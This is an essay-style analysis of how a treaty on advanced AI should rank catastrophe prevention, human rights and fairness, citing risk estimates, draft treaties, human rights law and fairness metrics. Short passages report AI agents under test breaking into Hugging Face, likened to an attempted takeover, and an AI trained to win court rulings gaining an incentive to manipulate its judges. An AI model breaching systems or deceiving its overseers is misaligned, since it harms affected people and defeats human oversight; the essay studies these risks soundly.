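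In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, then checked the company's reasoning. They agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

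Anthropic shared far more data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. If the risk is low because the models are limited, a low rating will not stay valid for long. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic drew a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), describing most current models as pretty well aligned but remaining very worried about future ones.

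In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano thinks the episode went nearly as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. What future agents will be able to do therefore matters more for a treaty than whether these agents wanted anything.

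Estimates of the future risk vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the extinction argument, quotes two by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Scher and colleagues collect several others in their draft treaty on superintelligence.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | An AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
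| Geoffrey Hinton, as possible advice to governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | The "existential threat", with no time limit |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | AI turns out to be catastrophic |
| Researchers surveyed at top AI conferences, 2023 | 38% of them said at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks |

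Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they describe different events over different periods. One of Hinton's two answers is at least five times the other, perhaps partly because only one has a time limit. Christiano also warns that there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no similar past events to compare it with, so any estimate is subjective.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. It predicts that AI will have about as much impact as the industrial revolution and will amplify dangers that societies already neglect, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The essay treats these dangers as serious, citing a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at only one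 or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Sceptics of this kind would oppose a treaty built around superintelligence, but they could support a minimum level of protection against catastrophes, including mass death from an AI-assisted pandemic.

None of this gives a treaty body a figure it could use, but the chance of catastrophe is high enough to support the argument for putting prevention first. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent risk, such as in the nuclear industry. Even if the usual estimates were a hundred times too high, a one-in-a-thousand risk of an event that could kill everyone would still be alarming.

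### Draft treaties that put safety first

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to turn this argument into law. It proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft is more detailed. It would limit AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose sanctions and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

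The draft's ban on research shows how putting one goal first can lead to further restrictions. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10^24 operations, the draft's upper limit, would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft requires no approval below that level, so a limit on computation alone would stop working. The drafters think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but accept it here because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

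On benefits, the draft would let people keep using existing AI, and it makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that join might also get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These are inducements to sign, which are a weaker basis for sharing benefits than a right to a fair share. On rights, Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the powers to monitor computing and track researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards, but in their explanation of the plan these are optional, with no minimum that every government must meet.

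They also leave open when the restrictions would end. Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Political leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

A more urgent gap is the use of models that are already trained. The plan focuses on preventing new training because controls on use would be more invasive. But its drafters acknowledge that governments would need such controls if a model could already do much of the work of AI research. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that models may be close to this point. A 2027 version of the treaty might therefore have to intrude further on privacy and commercial freedom than the 2025 draft.

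In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, urged the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. He thinks other countries could verify the ban because one company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, and satellites can see the data centres. More than 150 British and Canadian legislators have warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Miotti argues from survival and national security, and doesn't discuss how to protect rights during enforcement or how countries would share the benefits of the AI that remained legal.

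Whether such an agreement would lower the risk depends partly on when governments sign it. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence might become too small to monitor. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) assumes that great powers could not switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That incentive is weak if a government believes superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals, but it is better than nothing, and inspections would make cheating slower and more expensive. An agreement could probably reduce the risk for some years, though nobody can say by how much.

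A government might also conclude that a rival was building superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could then have to weigh the danger of the secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A rule that puts safety first would not help them choose, since they would be trying to stay safe either way.

### The case against first place

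Strictly ranking catastrophe prevention first can require large sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk, as the Delaney Clause on food additives showed. A defender can reply that the reductions available today are large. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a working treaty might lower it by several percentage points, and most people would give up a good deal of privacy for that. But the ranking would still require such sacrifices once only tiny reductions were left.

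Scher and colleagues themselves accept some risk for the sake of other values. They would let existing AI chips remain in use, even though dismantling the chips and their supply chain might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding them. They also consider it morally undesirable to monitor people's home computers, whether or not it would work.

Disagreement about probabilities causes a different problem. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the risk and decide when to relax the limits. Governments might reject its estimate because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or because they cared more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI. However, governments have accepted intrusive rules without agreeing on a number. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one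 in three or more. That was a personal judgment, but states later accepted international inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Such a shared fear may be enough to ban a particular activity. Strictly ranking safety first would also require the treaty body to decide which of two similar policies was slightly safer, and experts whose estimates range from 10 to 50 percent can't reliably judge that.

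Governments could also use safety as a pretext. Persuasion reports that the US government, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a scaled-back version of the company's Mythos model. Anthropic had to disable both models. The alarm may have been sincere, but such controls can also preserve a country's lead, and foreign governments cannot easily tell which purpose they serve. Under a treaty, the same problem could last for decades. Finke expects that some actors might try to keep the restrictions after AI had become safe, while companies would try to meet the conditions for lifting them without making AI safer.

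Scher and colleagues reply that the danger of tyranny is greater without a treaty. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good argument for having an agreement but a poor one for letting safety override human rights within it, because governments could instead adopt an agreement that limits what inspectors and police may do.

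Critics also worry that warnings about extinction distract from better-established dangers. The essay on the safety movement complains that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who warned of extinction, drew vastly more attention than the summer's hacks by AI agents. A treaty body with a small staff would be similarly tempted to spend all its time on superintelligence and none on biased welfare software. But the essay's own example of pandemic preparation suggests that extinction warnings are not the main cause of neglect. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics since 2009. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations, even though AI was hardly competing for attention for much of that time. A separate budget for present harms would address the staffing problem better than ranking catastrophe lower would.

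The most difficult objection is that people might survive in a world not worth protecting. If an agreement's highest aim is only to keep humanity alive, a global police state that nobody could ever overthrow would count as a success. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by including the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, even if people survive. Scher and colleagues are less consistent. They fear permanent authoritarian rule, under which survival would be little comfort, but they also list police-state oppression with AI among the dangers that humanity could probably survive.

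Drafters could define a loss of human control as the permanent loss of people's ability to govern themselves, whether to machines or to other people. The top priority would then include some political rights as well as the right to life. It would also become harder to apply, because a measure that made an AI takeover less likely could make a human dictatorship more likely, and the treaty body would have to compare the two risks.

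### A floor or a strict rank

The premises support a minimum level of protection against catastrophe that no government should be free to trade away for economic growth or a lead over its rivals. The harm would be irreversible, the chance of it is real, and an agreement could probably reduce it. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent can still agree on this minimum, because both figures are far too high. Ranking safety strictly above other values would also require that every further reduction in risk be worth any loss of rights or fairness, which does not follow from the premises.

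For now, a strict rank and a floor might lead to similar policies, because if the risk is anywhere near 10 percent, perhaps no available policy would bring it below a sensible ceiling. As AI became safer, governments could relax the restrictions under a floor but not under a strict rank. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closer to a floor, even though it looks like a clear case of putting safety first, because they want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

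The floor could still include a strict rule that states can obey completely, such as a ban on building superintelligence without proof that people can control it. To justify reading the hospital group's patient files on grounds of catastrophic safety, inspectors would have to explain how its specialised diagnostic model could break that ban or push the total risk above the ceiling.

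## Whether human rights should come first

A treaty that capped the risk of catastrophe would still need to limit what governments may do to stay under the cap. Some lawyers and campaigners would therefore start with human rights and permit only safety measures that respect them. Their main practical argument is that governments have already accepted human rights as law. Every UN member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and about 80 percent of countries have ratified four or more, according to UN figures cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026).

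Judges have also spent decades working out what these treaties require, but there is no comparable body of law on preventing AI catastrophes. An inspector who wants the hospital group's patient files can look up how courts have weighed medical privacy against other interests. Courts have probably never had to decide how dangerous a model must be before foreign officials may read its training data.

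Putting human rights first usually means requiring whoever wants to limit a right to justify doing so, as UNESCO's recommendation does, rather than ranking rights strictly above other values. Most rights are qualified, so a government may limit them if it can meet a standard such as the proportionality test. A few are absolute. For example, a government may never torture anyone, even to learn where a rival state is secretly training a superintelligence.

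### The campaign for a rights-based treaty

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, has pressed for an international AI treaty for years. Its president, Merve Hickok, and the diplomacy professor John Shattuck made the case in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* in March 2024, when the Council of Europe was about to finish the Framework Convention. They objected to the proposed exemptions for companies and national security. They thought the dangers were clearest in the private sector, where biased systems were already affecting decisions on jobs, credit and healthcare. They also reported Stuart Russell's warning to the delegates that a treaty that left out private companies would ignore the greatest risk to public safety, and that governments could use a national security exclusion as an excuse for mass surveillance at home. On this view,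 the same exemptions weaken both safety and rights.

Hickok and Shattuck proposed keeping the treaty broad and giving reluctant countries more time. If absolutely necessary, they would have let a country claim an exception for a specific purpose when it ratified. This would at least have kept one country's difficulties from lowering the standard for everyone. But an American exception for private companies would have left much the same gap, since many leading developers are American.

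In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (November 2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues discuss the choice of the next UN Secretary-General. They want whoever is chosen to build on the UN's existing work, which they describe as grounded in human rights. They single out a 2021 report by the UN's human rights office, which recommended that governments ban AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

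The first of these recommendations does put human rights first, because no benefit could justify a system that failed the test. It is also much firmer than the Framework Convention, which only requires governments to assess whether they need a ban. For AGI, it might have nearly the same effect as a safety rule, because developers who could not keep a system from killing people could hardly claim to operate it in compliance with human rights law.

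### Negative rights as limits on AI

The most detailed proposal, *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), would use one set of rights both as international law and as a technical constraint inside AI systems. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that an autonomous system needs general principles because it will meet situations its designers never thought of. People disagree too much about "human values" as a whole for a binding treaty to enforce them, but governments might agree on negative rights, which protect people from interference such as killing, torture or the seizure of their property. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as an education.

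Bajgar and Horenovsky prefer negative rights partly because every AI system can respect them. It makes sense to require a stock-trading program not to harm anyone, but not to require it to provide pensions, which is naturally the state's job. They also expect governments to agree on negative rights more easily. Practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, often through criminal law, and governments can agree on these protections without agreeing on the reasons for them. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even governments that abuse human rights would not want machines to violate those rights autonomously. This is plausible for a robot that attacks people in the street, but less so for surveillance software that a government bought to watch its critics. The proposal also sets aside military and other security uses.

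Under the proposal, states would list the protected rights in a convention, perhaps under the UN. National courts would do most of the enforcing, and a specialised international agency could assess risks and settle disputes between states. An AI system's behaviour would comply with human rights if these courts and commissions would judge that it did. The AI would therefore need to predict rulings, as a company's lawyers do, but would not need a theory of rights. It could learn from human feedback, statutes and case law, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Private firms would supply much of the remaining training data, and only a small minority of cases would reach a court.

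Before acting, the AI would estimate how likely its plan was to violate a right and how serious the violation would be. Cutting off someone's finger would carry a lower penalty than killing them. The system would block any plan above a threshold of expected harm and discourage the rest in proportion to their risk. The threshold cannot be zero, because nearly every action carries some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, but both researchers think advanced AI might do far better.

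The penalty also has to be large enough that success at the task can never make up for it. If R is the most the system can earn from its task and *p* is the highest tolerable chance of a violation, the penalty should be R ÷ *p*. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn at most 100 points and its makers will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The penalty for a death is then 100 ÷ 0.0001, or a million points. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, ten times the most the robot could earn, so the robot rejects it. A plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected penalty of 10 points, and the robot may choose that plan if it would clean much better that way.

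The paper actually defines *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right, which must be a mistake. With *p* at 99.99 percent, the penalty would be just over 100 points, and the robot could gain points from a plan that would probably kill someone.

Bajgar and Horenovsky call their rule "human rights primacy", but it is closer to a floor combined with weights than to a strict ranking. Nothing can justify a risk of violating human rights above a threshold *p*, but the system weighs smaller risks against success. This avoids the paralysis of a strict ranking, though somebody still has to choose *p*, and the AI's own probability estimates have to be reliable.

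The formula also works only if the system's total score has an upper limit, and imposing one can distort the system's choices. An owner might prefer a 25 percent chance of 1,000 happy descendants to a 50 percent chance of 100. If the designers score these outcomes 99 and 90 to keep the total under 100, the first gamble is worth about 25 points and the second 45, so the AI picks the second, against the owner's preference.

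A harder problem is that training an AI to win favourable rulings gives it an incentive to manipulate the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest letting the judges revise their rulings later, with better AI tools to uncover deception. Another idea is to choose at random which plans the AI may carry out and have a future court judge only the others, so that the AI's actions cannot have influenced the verdict. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that the problem remains open. For AGI, this is probably the proposal's most serious weakness, because a system that manipulated its judges once might do something that no later ruling could reverse.

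The proposal deliberately leaves out a lot. Governments would need other rules to protect competition and financial stability, and the proposal offers little protection against harms that emerge from society as a whole, such as those of social media. Animals and digital minds would get rights only once a consensus formed. The proposal also excludes a country's claim to a share of AI's benefits, because that is a claim to receive something.

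The convention could also miss a gradual loss of human control. If people willingly let AI run their companies and ministries, the AI might not kill, torture or rob anyone. To cover this, the convention would have to protect people's ability to govern themselves, which would be much harder to agree on than a ban on murder. Bajgar and Horenovsky worry that negotiators would weaken even the basic list. That worry is realistic, because the Framework Convention became weaker from draft to draft.

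### The right to life and mass death

Some people would say that safety and human rights do not need to be ranked, because a catastrophe would violate the right to life on the largest possible scale. Alexander and Simon write that people have an "absolute right" to their states' protection from AI harms, though their paper is mainly about whether future AI systems could have rights.

The best test of this claim is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. It interprets the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. General comments do not bind states, but the Committee monitors the Covenant and lawyers take its views seriously.

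Much of the comment supports the claim. The Committee calls life "the supreme right" and its protection a prerequisite for all other human rights, which is also the central argument for putting preventing extinction first. States must protect life against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee also expects states to prepare, when necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. The heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe, so a government would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

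A state must also make sure that companies based on its territory respect the lives of people abroad, if the companies' activities affect those lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably goes beyond the usual test. A state normally owes duties to people under its power or effective control, whereas the Committee asks whether the state controls their enjoyment of the right to life. Under the Committee's test, the United States would owe a duty to people in Kenya whom an American company's AI model might foreseeably kill, even though it has no power over them in any ordinary sense.

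The Committee's position on weapons is close to the precautions that AI safety campaigners want. It says that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Russell would for AI in general. States must also refrain from developing weapons of mass destruction and stop their spread.

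However, the general duty is only one of "due diligence", which requires states to take reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them. A government could accept that AI might cause mass deaths and still argue that halting training would be a disproportionate burden. The comment mentions precaution and future generations in a paragraph on the environment, and the only AI it discusses is autonomous weapons. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of the meeting, the chair reminded members debating the draft that it was about the right to life, not weapons of mass destruction, and that they need not cover every possible link. A lawyer could extend the reasoning to AGI, but the Committee has not done so.

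Such a duty may achieve little by itself, as nuclear weapons show. The Committee had already written in *CCPR General Comment No. 14* of 1984 that designing, testing, making and possessing them were among the greatest threats to the right to life. The United States, Russia, Britain and France are all parties to the Covenant and still have nuclear weapons. Progress on disarmament so far has come mostly from treaties with specific limits and inspections.

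The right to life does not give governments unlimited power either. The Committee tells states to prevent suicides "without violating their other Covenant obligations", and to keep the punishments for killing compatible with the rest of the Covenant. By the same reasoning, inspectors who invoke the right to life in the hospital dispute would still have to respect the patients' privacy as far as they could. The conflict between safety and rights would become a conflict between two rights, which is an improvement because both sides would argue under the same law and the same proportionality test. Somebody would still have to decide which right takes priority.

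### Whether some rights outrank others

Officially, no human right takes priority over another. In the *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), governments at the World Conference on Human Rights declared all human rights "universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated" and said the international community must treat them "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis".

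One reason to resist a ranking is that governments can use it to drop the rights they dislike. When the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, South Africa's representative wanted to limit part of it to "fundamental" rights, arguing that men and women "had and always would have different rights". Kapelańska-Pręgowska (2019) recounts the episode in *Primus Inter Pares?*, a study of what lawyers mean by "fundamental". They seem to mean many things by it. Mexico, for example, once told the International Court of Justice that a detained foreigner's right to contact a consulate was a fundamental human right.

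Indivisibility is a good rule for a government deciding which rights to support, but it does not help a judge who has to choose between two of them. Like the OECD's description of its AI principles as "complementary", it rules out ignoring either side but gives no way to decide between them.

Scholars have kept looking for a hierarchy anyway. Meron (1986), in *On a Hierarchy of International Human Rights*, wrote that the search "continues unabated", despite a well-known attack by the French lawyer Prosper Weil on the idea that some international norms carry more weight than others. Farer (1992), in *The Hierarchy of Human Rights*, describes four candidates for the top:

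| Candidate | Who favoured it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rights that states may never suspend, such as life and physical security | Leading US human rights organisations | Nearly everyone accepts them, and people who live in fear do not use their other rights |
| Subsistence | Advocates of basic needs | Other rights are irrelevant to someone who is starving |
| Subsistence and physical security, with the liberties they depend on, including political participation | The philosopher Henry Shue | People are secure only if they can influence the institutions that protect them |
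| Fair elections | The Reagan administration | Once people vote in fair elections, the other rights follow in time |

Most of these arguments rest on the claim that the other rights are worthless or unsafe without the favoured one. Each is fairly convincing, but they cannot all establish a single top right. The argument for putting survival first rests on the same kind of claim. But food and physical security are just as necessary, and nobody concludes that a state may do anything to provide them.

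Farer's account also gives a practical reason to concentrate on a short list of rights. There is no world police force, so human rights depend heavily on officials' fear of losing legitimacy, and campaigners can use that fear only while nearly everyone agrees that the right exists. Violations of civil and political rights are also easier to monitor, and one person can mostly enjoy these rights without leaving less for others, whereas there is no agreement on how to divide a country's income. This supports Bajgar and Horenovsky's choice of negative rights, although the argument is more about which rights outsiders can enforce than about which matter most.

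A separate question is whether human rights as a whole outrank other international law, such as a future agreement on AI inspections. Kapelańska-Pręgowska reports that monitoring bodies and most scholars reject a ranking among rights, but a lawyer who agrees with them can still think that rights override, for example, the immunity of states from foreign courts. De Wet (2007) argues that state practice has given human rights norms a special standing above other norms. *International Human Rights Law, Normative Hierarchy, and Development Policy* (McInerney-Lankford and Fellmeth, 2022) also places human rights law higher, because of its close connection with human dignity.

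However, Kapelańska-Pręgowska notes that the International Court of Justice has also called state immunity a fundamental principle. No treaty may override a few peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, but for other rules it is debatable which would prevail in a conflict. Drafters who want human rights to limit an AGI agreement should say so in its text, because they cannot count on general international law to impose that limit.

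### Companies, governments and courts

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build most of the leading AI models. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that applying human rights law between private parties is still controversial. In some countries, mainly in Europe, constitutional rights already apply directly to private parties. The usual answer is that states must regulate companies, as the Human Rights Committee says. Bajgar and Horenovsky would likewise use national law to hold the makers and operators of AI systems responsible. Regulation is a good answer where the government is willing to act, but if it isn't, people in other countries who face the same danger have few ways to force it to regulate.

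Governments also interpret the same rights differently. Bajgar and Horenovsky count China among the countries that recognise human rights to some extent, because its constitution lists them, but China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would give national and regional bodies some room to interpret the rights. As a precaution, AI systems could then avoid anything that a body anywhere might treat as a violation, which could give the strictest country a veto. For example, if one country decided that summarising a newspaper article violated the publisher's property rights, an AI system might refuse to summarise such articles in every country.

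Another difficulty is that human rights law deals better with identifiable victims than with small risks to everyone. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which Alexander and Simon cite for the duty to protect people from private killers, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person, and decided that they had not failed in this duty. The Human Rights Committee similarly forbids states to deport people who would face a real risk of death, but the risk must be personal except in the most extreme cases. If an AI project has a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody, it exposes each person to a serious risk, but nobody can show that it threatens them in particular.

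The Committee does expect states to deal with general dangers such as industrial accidents and pollution, so their duties are wider than this. The problem is more about who can bring a case. An AGI treaty could solve it by letting other governments or the treaty's own inspectors file complaints without first finding a victim.

Safety measures usually affect people or companies that are easy to identify, such as a patient whose records an inspector opens, a researcher whom the police follow or a company that loses its licence. Human rights law is therefore much better suited to limiting safety measures than to deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A treaty could set the maximum acceptable risk separately and require governments to stay within it by means that respect human rights. If no such means were enough, governments could restrict qualified rights such as privacy as far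 as necessary, but not absolute rights such as freedom from torture.

Litigation is also slow, and a judgment that comes after a catastrophe is useless. Advisory opinions would help, and Bajgar and Horenovsky expect courts to give more of them. Another remedy comes from death penalty law, under which international bodies can ask a state to postpone an execution while they review the case. The Human Rights Committee insists that the state must wait, because an execution is irreversible. An AGI treaty could give its reviewers the same power over training runs and inspections. In the hospital dispute, they could order the patient files to stay closed and the training run to stay on hold until they decided. This would protect the patients' privacy and everyone's safety in the meantime, but people who needed the diagnostic model would have to wait.

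## Where fairness belongs, between people and between states

Human rights law already protects fairness between people, mostly under the name of non-discrimination. Drafters of an AGI treaty could give it the same rank as other human rights, and judges would know roughly how to apply it. No comparable body of law entitles one country to a share of another's AI, so governments have to bargain over access, profits and the burden of restrictions, and many have little to offer. If a treaty promised only "fairness", lawyers could use the term to argue for equal treatment of people, but fairness between states would depend on the goodwill of the leading AI states.

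### What a duty not to discriminate leaves open

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software, explains that EU law relies on a right to non-discrimination, not on "fairness". A court asks whether a practice puts someone at a particular disadvantage because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, but a practice that does so may still be lawful if it passes a proportionality test. A treaty could adopt this standard for AI, oblige governments to make developers test for discrimination, and give people who are disadvantaged a right to complain.

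Testing a system for fairness requires a numerical measure, and researchers have proposed several. Demographic parity means the system selects the same share of each group. Equalized odds means it makes mistakes at the same rates in each group. Predictive parity means its favourable predictions are equally reliable for each group. A system usually cannot satisfy all three at once, even though each sounds reasonable.

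Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 50 would repay a loan. In group B, where incomes are lower, only 20 would. In both groups the model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not, so it approves 40 + 10 = 50 people in group A and 16 + 16 = 32 in group B. The last two columns show what happens if the bank adjusts its decisions in group B to meet a different definition of fairness.

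| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, approvals equally reliable | Group B, same approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approved | 50 | 32 | 10 | 50 |
| Share of them who repay | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% at most |
| Share of would-be repayers refused | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% at best |

Half the borrowers in group B default, and if the bank's error rates are the same for both groups, group B's approval rate is only 64 percent of group A's. Under the four-fifths rule from American employment law, a ratio below 80 percent counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). If the bank instead makes its approvals equally reliable for both groups, it turns away most of the people in group B who would have repaid. To approve half of each group, it has to lend to at least 30 people in group B who will default.

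A more accurate model would narrow these gaps, but only a perfect one would close them. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. Treating the groups alike requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both. If the scores are also accurate as probabilities, each group's scores must add up to the number of people in it who repay. In the example, this gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 for group A and 80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the model would have to know exactly who will repay. If both groups repaid at the same rate, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

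According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, so adding more definitions of fairness does not help. Approximate fairness is still possible, but the more the groups differ, the more fairness a developer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

Existing laws mostly leave open which measure of fairness to use. The EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify a measure, while New York City makes employers compare selection rates, which can miss other kinds of discrimination. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) adds that employers often cannot find out which definition their software suppliers chose. Employers and suppliers can then both claim to comply while the combined system discriminates.

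A treaty that imposed one formula on every use of AI would be worse. For a diagnostic model, it probably matters most that doctors do not miss the disease more often in one group. For a job advertisement, it may matter more who sees it. The treaty could instead require developers to name the measure they chose, justify it and publish their results on the others. A court could then decide whether any remaining disadvantage was proportionate. Even good results would not prove that a system was fair, because the data can be biased too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a study of hiring data by Sariola and colleagues, in which rebalancing the data seemed to produce parity but left a gap of about 10 percent by a more independent measure. Testing also reduces privacy, because somebody has to know the patients' ethnicity to find out whether the hospital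 group's model works equally well for every ethnic group.

### Whether everyone has a claim on advanced AI

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that Volvo's approach should be the rule. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, including people who had no direct part in making them. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be one of the companies that had to share.

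Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments. The first is that people have rights to essentials such as food, health and education, so they have a claim on a technology that is the only way, or the best feasible way, to provide them. This claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI may not yet be necessary to meet most of those needs. The second is that anyone who can do enormous good at little cost ought to do it. Advanced AI is very expensive to build, but they think the expense should be compared with the gains, which could be vastly larger.

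The third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and technology is one of the main ways to reduce such gaps. Critics can agree that this is unfair and still deny that it creates duties for people who did nothing to cause it. That objection does not apply to the fourth argument, which is about what AI developers have taken. They build on centuries of science, publicly funded education and data from people all over the world, and so owe something in return. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people owe nothing for benefits they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies gather public knowledge actively and on an industrial scale. The last argument is that the rules of the world economy are coercive and unjust, so those who profit from them should help remedy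 the injustice.

These arguments make a good case that everyone is owed something, but they don't establish how much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others and reject only an exclusive right to the benefits. The claims also belong to people, while a treaty would mostly deliver benefits through governments, which might keep them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, ask whether equal shares should go to states or to individuals. If India and Malta received the same amount, Malta would get more than 2,000 times as much per person.

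The best legal support for the claim is the right to science. Under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the clause in 1948 because they considered access to science essential for economic development. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 made a similar right legally binding. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, drew attention to the unequal distribution of science's benefits and risks in *General comment No. 25* (2020).

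However, Article 27 also protects the interests of inventors, and the Covenant is vague about what countries owe each other. Its parties recognise "the benefits to be derived" from scientific cooperation. The committee thinks this reinforces a general duty to cooperate, but Achermann and Besson, in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, still ask what the duties are and who bears them. The United States, where many leading developers are based, has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. Poorer countries can therefore use the right to science as an argument in negotiations, but a court probably would not enforce it against an AI company.

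### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an earlier bargain between governments over a dangerous technology. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material.

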